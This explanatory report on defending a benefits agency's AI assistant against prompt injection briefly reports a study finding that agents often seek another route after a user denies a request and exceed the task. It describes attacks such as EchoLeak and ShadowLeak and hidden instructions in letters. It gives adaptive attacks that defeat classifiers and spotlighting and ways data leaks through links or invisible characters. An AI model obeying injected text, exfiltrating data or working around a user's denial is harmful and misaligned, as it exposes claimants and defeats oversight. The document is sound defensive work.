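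Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the same finding, according to the entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) in the GCVE vulnerability database. CISA did so only three days after the advisory, so its record probably adds little independent evidence. Microsoft's statement deserves more weight because the company runs the service and is best placed to search its records.

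EchoLeak was one of several such flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hidden instruction in a Gmail message could make the research agent send inbox data to an attacker's web address. Because the request came from the service's own servers, the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its network. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August. In October 2025, GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) recorded another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, again with no known exploitation.

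Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the EchoLeak attack to SP 800-53 controls, including SI-10 on input validation, AC-6 on least privilege and SC-7 on boundary protection. An assessor could have found safeguards in place for both input and the boundary, and the attack would still have worked. The boundary rule failed in the same way as the benefits agency's, because the data went to a destination that the rule allowed.

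### Classifiers, markings and training

A guardrail is a filter or rule meant to block harmful inputs or outputs of a model. The most common guardrail against injection is an input classifier, usually a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. It scores each piece of text before the main model reads it. The operator chooses how suspicious a text must be before the classifier blocks it, and a stricter setting blocks more harmless text. At the benefits agency, such a false alarm could mean that nobody considers a genuine claimant's medical evidence until a member of staff notices.

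Another method is to mark the untrusted text. In spotlighting, the application wraps retrieved documents in delimiters and tells the model in the system prompt that anything inside them is data. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the document so that the request comes last in the prompt. Both methods are easy to implement, but they depend on the model prioritizing one piece of text over another, which is the tendency the attacker is trying to defeat.

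Developers can strengthen this tendency by training the model on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, and rewarding it for following the higher-ranked source. The developer's instructions usually rank above the user's, and the user's above anything in a document or a tool's output. An agency that rents a model can do little to change this training.

The choice of filters may be narrower in a government region. CSA-in-a-Box's *Data safety for LLM and chatbot workloads on Azure*, a technical guide last updated in May 2026, compares Microsoft's commercial cloud with Azure Government. Microsoft's injection classifier, Prompt Shields, is available in the Arizona and Virginia government regions, as is a service that finds and masks personal details. Three content filters are missing:

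- groundedness detection, which checks whether the source documents support an answer
- custom categories, which let a customer define its own types of forbidden content
- multimodal filtering, which examines text and images together

Defender for AI, which raises alerts about jailbreaks and stolen credentials, is also unavailable there, and Microsoft has enabled only part of its abuse monitoring. None of the three missing filters is primarily a defence against injection, so the forged letter would face much the same defences in either cloud. Configuration probably matters more. The default settings listed in the guide check the user's prompt for attacks, but Prompt Shields screens retrieved documents only if the application sends them. An agency that relied on the defaults could therefore be screening its caseworkers' prompts but not claimants' letters. Other providers offer different filters,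 and the lists change, so an agency needs to check each service in the region it will use.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Real attackers can study the defence and keep rewriting their text until something works, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than the attacks on a fixed list.

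CAISI measured prompt injection with AgentDojo, a public test suite that gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. Each test asks the agent to do a legitimate task and plants a malicious one in the data it reads. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was among the best models at resisting these attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know much about the system.

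CAISI ran a further test with five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt at each task, and 80% with 25 attempts. Success rates varied widely between tasks, with a high rate for running a malicious program and a low one for stealing large amounts of data.

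That model is now two years old, so the 81% is a poor guide to current models, but the gap between old and new attacks has persisted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

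All three kinds of defence did badly against attacks adapted to them. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching held the success rate to as little as 1%. A search program that repeatedly rewrote the attack and kept the versions that worked best raised the rate above 95% for both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of the four input classifiers, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%.

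Many of the successful injections looked like routine paperwork. One was a note about a company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. Another presented the malicious task as an access check required before the user's request. A classifier cannot recognize such texts as attacks without information about the organization's real policies, and a benefits agency has many of them.

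The attackers in this study could spend heavily on computing, and against the classifiers they received a confidence score after each attempt. Real attackers may not have these advantages, but human attackers did well with much less. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, people working with limited feedback collectively broke all of them, while the search program broke 69%. The researchers also found that combining several filters did not solve the problem. They still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which may well make up much of what an agency receives.

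A larger contest tested complete models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. More capable models were not consistently safer, so an agency cannot judge a model's resistance by its general ability. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were also likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

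### Success rates reported in 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, at least in their developers' own tests. Developers publish these results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The table's results for Anthropic come from accounts of its system cards by VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026). The results for OpenAI come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

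| Model and date | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Same | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in the June card | Coding agent, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
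| Claude Fable 5, June | Same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | Rate per attempt | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, August | Indirect attacks on agents | Rate per attempt | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Direct attacks | Reported as a robustness score | 0.01% | Cross |
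| GPT-6 Sol, October | Indirect attacks | Reported as a robustness score | 2.87% | Cross |

These figures cannot be used to rank the companies because the settings and attackers differ. In OpenAI's own tests, direct injection almost never succeeds, but indirect injection still succeeds about 3% of the time. The benefits agency should care most about the indirect figure, because the letters its caseworkers receive are a greater risk than the caseworkers themselves. TechRepublic points out that the August percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

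Tests from outside the companies also show progress, though not a solution. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection. In November the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a single working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune. The company also describes its benchmark as the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which implies that this model had resisted the others.

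### Small rates and many documents

A prompt injection attack with a 1% success rate is still likely to succeed at least once if the attacker can try many times. If each hostile document succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* documents is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that chance passes 50% at the 69th document and reaches about 99.3% at the 500th.

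At GPT-6 Sol's attack success rate of 2.87%, 100 hostile documents would give a 95% chance of at least one successful attack. To keep the overall risk from 500 hostile documents below 1%, the agency would need a model that fails only about once in 50,000 attempts. Every indirect rate in the table is far higher than that. The formula counts only hostile documents, and a small agency may never receive 500 of them. But a forged letter costs very little to make, and an online portal may accept hundreds.

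The test results do not support the assumption that attempts are independent. If CAISI's 25 attempts had been independent, the average success rate would have risen from 57% to practically 100%, but it reached 80%. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 would likewise have risen from 17.8% to practically 100% over 200 attempts, but it reached 78.6%. The likely reason is that the average combines tasks where the attack nearly always works with tasks where it nearly always fails, and repeating the attack makes little difference in the second group.

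For the benefits agency, 500 copies of the same letter are therefore closer to one attempt than to 500. An attacker who varies the letters gets a success rate closer to the formula's prediction, and one who learns from the agency's replies could exceed it. So the 99.3% is an illustration and should not go into a risk register as a forecast. But the measured success rates after repeated attempts are still far too high for an agency to rely on the model's resistance alone.

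### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, argues that no finite set of guardrails can be complete. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

The proof starts with a checker and a policy that forbids certain prompts. The checker is a program that approves a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. The argument assumes that everything an AI system does is computation and, at first, that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited.

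1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could add a harmless sentence to the front and get a longer one that is still forbidden.

2. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement that no program of length *n* or less can print a particular forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs are that short, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

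3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker approves one, and prints that prompt. The program has to contain the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n*, yet it has printed a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true.

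A second version covers real models, which can process only a limited amount of text at once. It assumes there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts. Vassilev concludes from both versions that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt, and NIST announced the result in similar terms in June 2026.

This conclusion goes further than the three steps support. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without settling that question. A filter that rejected every input would stop every attack, although it would be useless. To rule out a good filter, the proof would also have to require that the filter accept legitimate text, which it does not. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence that real guardrails fail.

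Even if the conclusion is correct, the proof gives no method for finding a prompt that works and no estimate of how many exist, so the search might take an afternoon or many years. Vassilev says this himself and bases his practical advice on it. In NIST's announcement, he recommends that organizations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

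The proof also leaves open how well permissions work when software outside the model enforces them. Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes role-based access rules and approval steps for risky actions, but his theorems concern programs that evaluate prompts. If the agency's mail server accepts only the address on a claimant's record, it doesn't need to evaluate the prompt. The forged letter may still lead the model to write the email, but the server will not send it to the man's address.

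## Which designs limit the damage when an injection succeeds?

Some forged letters will get past any filter, so the benefits agency has to decide in advance what the assistant will be able to do if it follows the instructions in one. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker.

### Three conditions for data theft

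An agent can leak data when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The benefits assistant meets all three conditions because it has access to claim files, reads claimants' letters and can send email. Removing any one condition stops an attacker from using the forged letter to steal the former partner's address, but the drawbacks differ.

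- Without private data, the model would see the new letter and no claim file. It might still obey the hidden rule, but it would have nothing to send except text the attacker wrote. It also could not judge whether the letter changes the claim.
- Without untrusted text, the assistant would work only from the policy manual and from facts that staff had typed in. No outsider could plant an instruction, but caseworkers would have to read every letter themselves.
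- Without a way out, the assistant would write a draft and the caseworker would send it from her own mail program. The hidden rule could still spoil the draft, but nothing would leave until she sent it.

Removing the agent's ability to send data out is usually the least burdensome choice for this agency, since it adds a few seconds per case. The agency can also prevent the conditions for an attack from occurring at the same time, so that the model reading the letter has no email tool and the software sending the email doesn't follow instructions in the letter.

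The three conditions apply only to theft. An injected instruction to delete a file or stop a payment requires only a tool that can make that change. An agency that removed the assistant's email access but let it edit claim records would still be open to sabotage.

### Whose permissions the assistant uses

The application has to log in to the claims database to fetch anything. A shared account that can open every claim would break least privilege, and the database could not identify which caseworker a request was for. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) includes the rule that an agent should never read, write or execute data that its user has no permission to access. The benefits agency could instead apply this rule, as follows.

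1. The caseworker's login token arrives with her question.
2. The application exchanges it at the identity service for a narrower token. This one names both the caseworker and the assistant, allows reading of one claim, and expires after five minutes.
3. The database checks the narrower token itself and does not rely on the application's word.
4. The database log records both names, so an investigator can separate what the caseworker did from what the assistant did for her.

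The email tool gets a different token, valid for one message. The application keeps all tokens out of the model's context, because an injected instruction could make the model print any token there.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft. Someone who copies a five-minute token from a log has five minutes to use it, whereas a permanent password works until somebody changes it. Short lifetimes don't stop the forged letter, which takes effect within seconds of a genuine request, while the token is still valid. The caseworker's permissions don't protect this claim either, because she is allowed to open it, but they limit the loss to that one claim. With a shared account, the same letter could have exposed the address of every claimant in the city.

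*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a good way to test such limits. The researchers assumed that an injection had already succeeded, and inserted malicious tool calls directly into the model's run to see whether the surrounding software would stop them. An authorizing official could ask for the same test, because its result does not depend on how well a model resists a particular injection's wording. The limits reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

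An agent can still do damage within its permissions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents often look for another way after a user denies a request, and can go beyond the task without violating any permission. An agent working for a caseworker should therefore have no more access than the caseworker, and most of its tools should have less.

### Where data may go

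An egress allow-list blocks traffic to any destination not on the list. An approved mail server can still send messages to anyone, so the application should also control recipients. It should ignore any address the model writes and use the one on the claimant's record.

Data can also leave through the page that displays the AI's answer, as in EchoLeak, which used an automatically loaded image. Willison lists more than a dozen other products from which injected instructions could steal data, and says the vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system.

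For the benefits assistant, the simplest remedy is to display answers as plain text. If caseworkers want links to the policy manual, the application can build them from document numbers and discard any web address in the model's output. A content security policy, which limits the hosts a page may load material from, is a useful second barrier against images from unapproved hosts, but it generally will not stop someone from clicking a link.

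Allow-lists fail when an approved destination passes data on, as the Teams preview service did in EchoLeak, or when the list itself is wrong. An attacker who can pose as a claimant on the agency's portal may be able to change the claimant's email address there, and the application would then send the claimant's messages to the attacker. Address changes need their own check, such as a confirmation through the old address. There is good reason to add this check first, because the fraud works without any AI.

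### Human approval and fatigue

Many agents ask a person for approval before they act. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and products, found that commercial agents rely heavily on these prompts and lag behind research in using software to enforce permissions.

Permission prompts appear to be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of them. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

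Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a caseworker handling a real claim may be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to explain away. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time.

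Better prompts help limit the damage from a successful injection. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each use one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
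| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two screens could be chance, so the safest reading is that more information helped. Even with the best screen, volunteers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. On average, half the requests they saw were malicious, while a caseworker might see one forged letter a year and would probably be less vigilant.

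Human approval works best when it is rarely requested. A sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent may act freely, can reduce the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84%. Asking users to approve whole plans may also help, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, although many of those rejections may have been about taste rather than danger.

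The benefits agency could send letters with fixed wording automatically, ask the caseworker to read any free text, and require explicit approval for a new address or a change to payments. The approval screen should show the recipient, whether the address is on record, and which documents the message draws on.

### Plans that a letter cannot change

An agent normally chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, which gives a hostile document repeated chances to redirect it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

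| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile letter could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model does not read it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Alter the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that one document misjudged |
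| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt a value that the planner passes along unseen |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and a separate reading model | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Much as before, since this pattern targets hostile users |

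The fixed plan is a large improvement, but it protects only the choice of actions, not their contents. In a case study of an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction could still make the model encode sensitive data as invisible characters in a planned reply. Even an attentive user would probably miss the hidden data.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a fixed program with labels on data. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), he acknowledges a flaw in his design. The reading model cannot call tools, but an injection can make it return the wrong email address, which the planner will then use.

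Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL closes this hole. Applied to the caseworker's request, it would work roughly like this.

1. A trusted planner, which is a language model, receives her request and a description of the tools. It does not receive the letter. It writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language:

```
claim   = open_claim(4417)
letter  = newest_letter(claim)
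rules   = search_manual("medical evidence")
changed = ask_reader("Does the letter change the claim?",
                     claim, letter, rules, answer="yes or no")
if changed == "yes":
    draft = ask_reader("Draft the next steps",
                       claim, letter, rules, answer="text")
    send_email(to=claim.email, body=draft)
```

2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

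3. At each `ask_reader` line, the interpreter passes the documents to a quarantined reader, a model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the reader's answer in a variable, and the planner never sees what the variable contains.

4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. New values inherit the labels of whatever went into them, so `draft` counts as partly the work of an outsider.

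5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The agency's policy for email might require that the address come from its own records and that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message.

The hidden rule in the forged letter reaches only the model that reads it. The rule can cause a wrong "yes" or a strange draft, but it cannot add a second email, because the program was complete before any model read the letter. If the caseworker had instead asked the assistant to write to the address given in the letter, that address would carry the letter's label and, under the policy, the system would deny the call or ask her about it.

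The reader labels combine by intersection. In Microsoft's example, an assistant answers two emails for a worker named Alex. Alex and Priya may read the first, which contains sales figures, and Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply that draws on both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant may not on its own send it to Marco. Likewise, a draft that mixed two claimants' files could not go to either claimant, whether the mixing came from an attack or an honest mistake.

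### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, the agent test suite that CAISI also used, while completing a comparable number of tasks, according to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Reruns in *SecureClaw* (2026), *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) support the claim about attacks but cast doubt on the claim about tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents.

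| Rerun | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version of CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL with data policies on | Not compared here | 18 of 48 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1, no data policies | 36.1% without CaMeL, 0.5% with it | 78.4% without, 38.1% with |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5, no data policies | 0.0% without, 0.0% with | 86.6% without, 73.2% with |

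The first two rows come from researchers with rival designs, who had an interest in CaMeL doing badly. SecureClaw itself completed 59 of the 97 tasks. The last two rows probably overstate CaMeL's performance, because the data policies were off and strict policies block further tasks. CaMeL does reduce the number of tasks completed, but by how much depends heavily on the model and the settings.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test on its own, but that is little evidence of how it would fare against adaptive attacks. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection against new tool calls does not depend on the letter's wording.

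Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to write the program before seeing any data. If a file contains an unexpected form, a normal agent can fetch another document, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the planner included that step.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together. One agent can paste text from an outside document into its instructions to another, which then treats the text as a trusted request. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their tests worked this way. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 0.2% to zero, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, to 66.0%.

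### Successors and products in 2026

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so a program may run for a long time before a policy stops it. Another successor to CaMeL, by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the whole program into a formal model and checks it before anything runs. An agency could then require every plan to get a supervisor's approval before changing a payment. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker produces an example of the failure and the planner tries again.

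*SPA* (2026) keeps labels attached from one request to the next. This matters for a claim file because a letter that arrives today may re-enter the context in six months. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their planner writes out branches for everything the screen might show. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but it remained open to what they call branch steering, in which an attacker cannot add a step but can trick the reader into choosing a harmful branch of the approved plan. For instance, a fake cookie notice could send the agent to a malicious site.

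In May 2026 Microsoft added one of these designs, FIDES, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack in which a bug report on a public website contains instructions for an agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The model follows the instructions and opens the file, which is labeled "private". The framework then blocks the comment because comments are public.

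FIDES is still experimental. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the framework treats its contents as trusted and public, so assessors have reason to check that every source is labelled. An agency that forgot to label its store of claimants' letters would get little protection from FIDES, even with it switched on. Microsoft also describes experimental support for the same kind of labels in GitHub's command-line coding agent.

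Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform instead checks proposed tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Such rules are easier to write than label policies, but judging intent probably takes another model, which an attacker may also be able to fool.

### The hidden PDF, run twice

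The model follows the hidden rule in both of these runs. Only the software around it differs.

| Stage | Without the limits | With the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening the claim | A shared account can open every claim | A five-minute token opens this claim only |
| Reading the letter | The model that reads it also holds the email tool | A reader without tools reads it |
| Obeying the hidden rule | The model calls the email tool with the man's address | The reader can only return a yes or no and a draft |
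| Sending | The mail server delivers to any address | The application fills in the address on record |
| Showing the answer | The page can load an image that carries data out | The page shows plain text |
| Outcome | The man learns where his former partner lives | Her address does not reach him |

The limits prevent the theft, provided that he has not already changed her email address on record. Several other kinds of harm remain possible:

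- The summary can be false. Hidden text could make the reader report that the injury has healed, and the caseworker might then reduce the payments on her own authority.
- The yes or no can be wrong, so that a claimant never hears about a form she needs to return.
- The email can reach the right person with the wrong contents, such as a telephone number that the man controls. Fixed wording prevents this, but free text does not.
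- The answer can ask the caseworker to forward the details herself, and no limit on the assistant's tools applies to her.
- She can paste hostile text into her own request, which the planner trusts.

The false summary is probably the worst of these, because reading letters is the assistant's main job and a check on tool calls will not detect a wrong sentence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) rightly counts a corrupted value as a successful attack, even if the agent makes no unplanned call. The agency's best protection is to require anyone deciding against a claimant to open the original document first. The caseworker would not see the white text there either, but would see that the visible letter does not support the summary.

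### Does this leave a useful agent?

Critics of these designs can point to the 29 tasks out of 97. People want agents because they can respond to what they find, but a fixed plan removes much of that ability, and data policies remove more. *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes the developers of another strict system, who found that many test tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". When the task is to do whatever an email asks, an attacker's instruction looks the same as a legitimate one.

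Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably secure while they depend on current language models, so it makes more sense to ask which useful agents people can build safely today. They think an email assistant's choice and order of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text anyway.

Some evidence also suggests that the loss in task completion can be reduced. On a test of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The system in *The LLMbda Calculus* lets programmers approve specific exceptions, which measurably reduced security, and it completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on.

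The objection is serious for a general office assistant. It is much weaker for a benefits agency, where caseworkers follow a small number of procedures thousands of times. Staff can write and test plans for the common procedures, and the assistant can return unusual letters to the caseworkers, who handled them before the agency had AI.

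## What happens to government data after it enters a prompt?

Copies of the caseworker's question may last for years after the benefits assistant answers it. Even without an attack, a medical letter that passed through the assistant once can remain in several places, each with its own deletion rules.

| Place | What it may hold | Who decides how long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application history | Questions, answers and sometimes the retrieved documents | Agency |
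| Application and mail logs | Full prompts and messages, if logging covers them | Agency |
| Provider's conversation store | Earlier messages, kept so that the next request can refer to them | Agency, through a setting |
| Abuse-monitoring store | Prompts and answers that the provider checks for misuse | Provider, with some exemptions |
| Agent memory | Notes the assistant carries from one session to the next | Agency |
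| Search index | Passages from documents, with their embeddings | Agency |
| Backups | Older copies of any of these | Whoever runs the system |

When a caseworker deletes a conversation, she may be removing it only from the application's history. The agency cannot delete everything, because a prompt that shaped a decision on a claim may be an official record that the law requires it to keep. A sensible aim is for the agency to keep one well-guarded copy and for the provider to keep none.

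### What the providers keep

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. AWS says Bedrock has FedRAMP Class D certification and approvals at IL4 and IL5 in the GovCloud regions, though agencies must check each model's status.

AWS's *Data retention* describes a Bedrock setting that controls what AWS stores. At "none", AWS writes no prompts or answers to durable storage. At "default", each model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep text to look for abuse. At "aws_review", AWS may keep the text and its staff may read it. If an agency using "none" calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock returns an error instead of processing the request and storing the text.

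Some of the strongest models require retention. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers the first two models, automated checks run on all the stored text and people may review what a classifier flags. The reviewers work for AWS, and Anthropic does not receive the text. Customers in a special programme are exempt until 31 December 2026. An agency that relies on this exemption needs to decide by then whether it can accept the retention.

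An agency can get this setting wrong. It applies to one region at a time, and in an unconfigured region each model uses its own default. A project's setting overrides the account's. AWS publishes a policy that prevents staff from choosing any value except "none", but the policy only blocks changes, so the agency apparently still has to set "none" in every region it uses. Some accounts have an older value, "provider_data_share", which permits AWS to pass text to the model's developer. AWS does not currently do this, but an agency has little reason to keep the permission.

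In its published terms, Microsoft lists several features that store data, including message history, batch processing and fine-tuning, and says its staff may analyse prompts and answers for harmful content or misuse. Some customers can apply for an exemption from this human review, although Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without it. Only part of the abuse monitoring is on in Azure Government, and Microsoft makes customers there responsible for reasonable safeguards of their own.

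How long Microsoft stores the data is also less clear than it used to be. Simon (2025) pointed out in a question on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, that the company's privacy page no longer gave the 30-day limit it had stated in September 2024. An agency should get the current figure in writing.

| Service | What the provider keeps | Can its staff read it? | Does it train models? | Where |
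| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on AWS | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Yes, AWS staff | No | Region that handles the request |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on AWS | Nothing | No stored text to read | No | Region that handles the request |
| OpenAI's closed models on AWS | Flagged prompts and answers, up to 30 days | AWS describes automated checks only | No | Region that handles the request |
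| OpenAI's models on Azure | Depends on the feature; 30-day limit for abuse monitoring in 2024 | Yes, unless the customer has an exemption | Not without permission | Depends on the type of deployment |
| OpenAI's models on Azure Government | Depends on the feature; partial abuse monitoring | Depends on which monitoring is on | Not without permission | Arizona, Virginia or a US government zone |

AWS says that it never uses prompts or answers to train base models, and that model developers cannot access the accounts where it runs their models. In GovCloud, customer data stays in the government regions, except for some technical metadata that may leave when a customer asks AWS to investigate a fault.

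An agency can also buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 2025 the standard business terms of all three ruled out training on customers' prompts by default but allowed some storage to detect abuse, for up to 30 days with OpenAI's API. Terms for government products can differ, and different companies may handle the prompts sent to the same model. When Microsoft began selling Claude, Anthropic ran the model on infrastructure it managed and handled the prompts itself, which it does not do on AWS. An agency therefore learns little from a promise about "Claude" or "GPT" unless it knows which company is running the model.

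### What a contract can require

A provider can change its documentation, so an agency needs the important promises in its contract. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to prohibit vendors from training commercially available AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent (memorandum M-25-22). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy through, has a newer clause that the law firm Bradley (2026) treats as part of the same policy.

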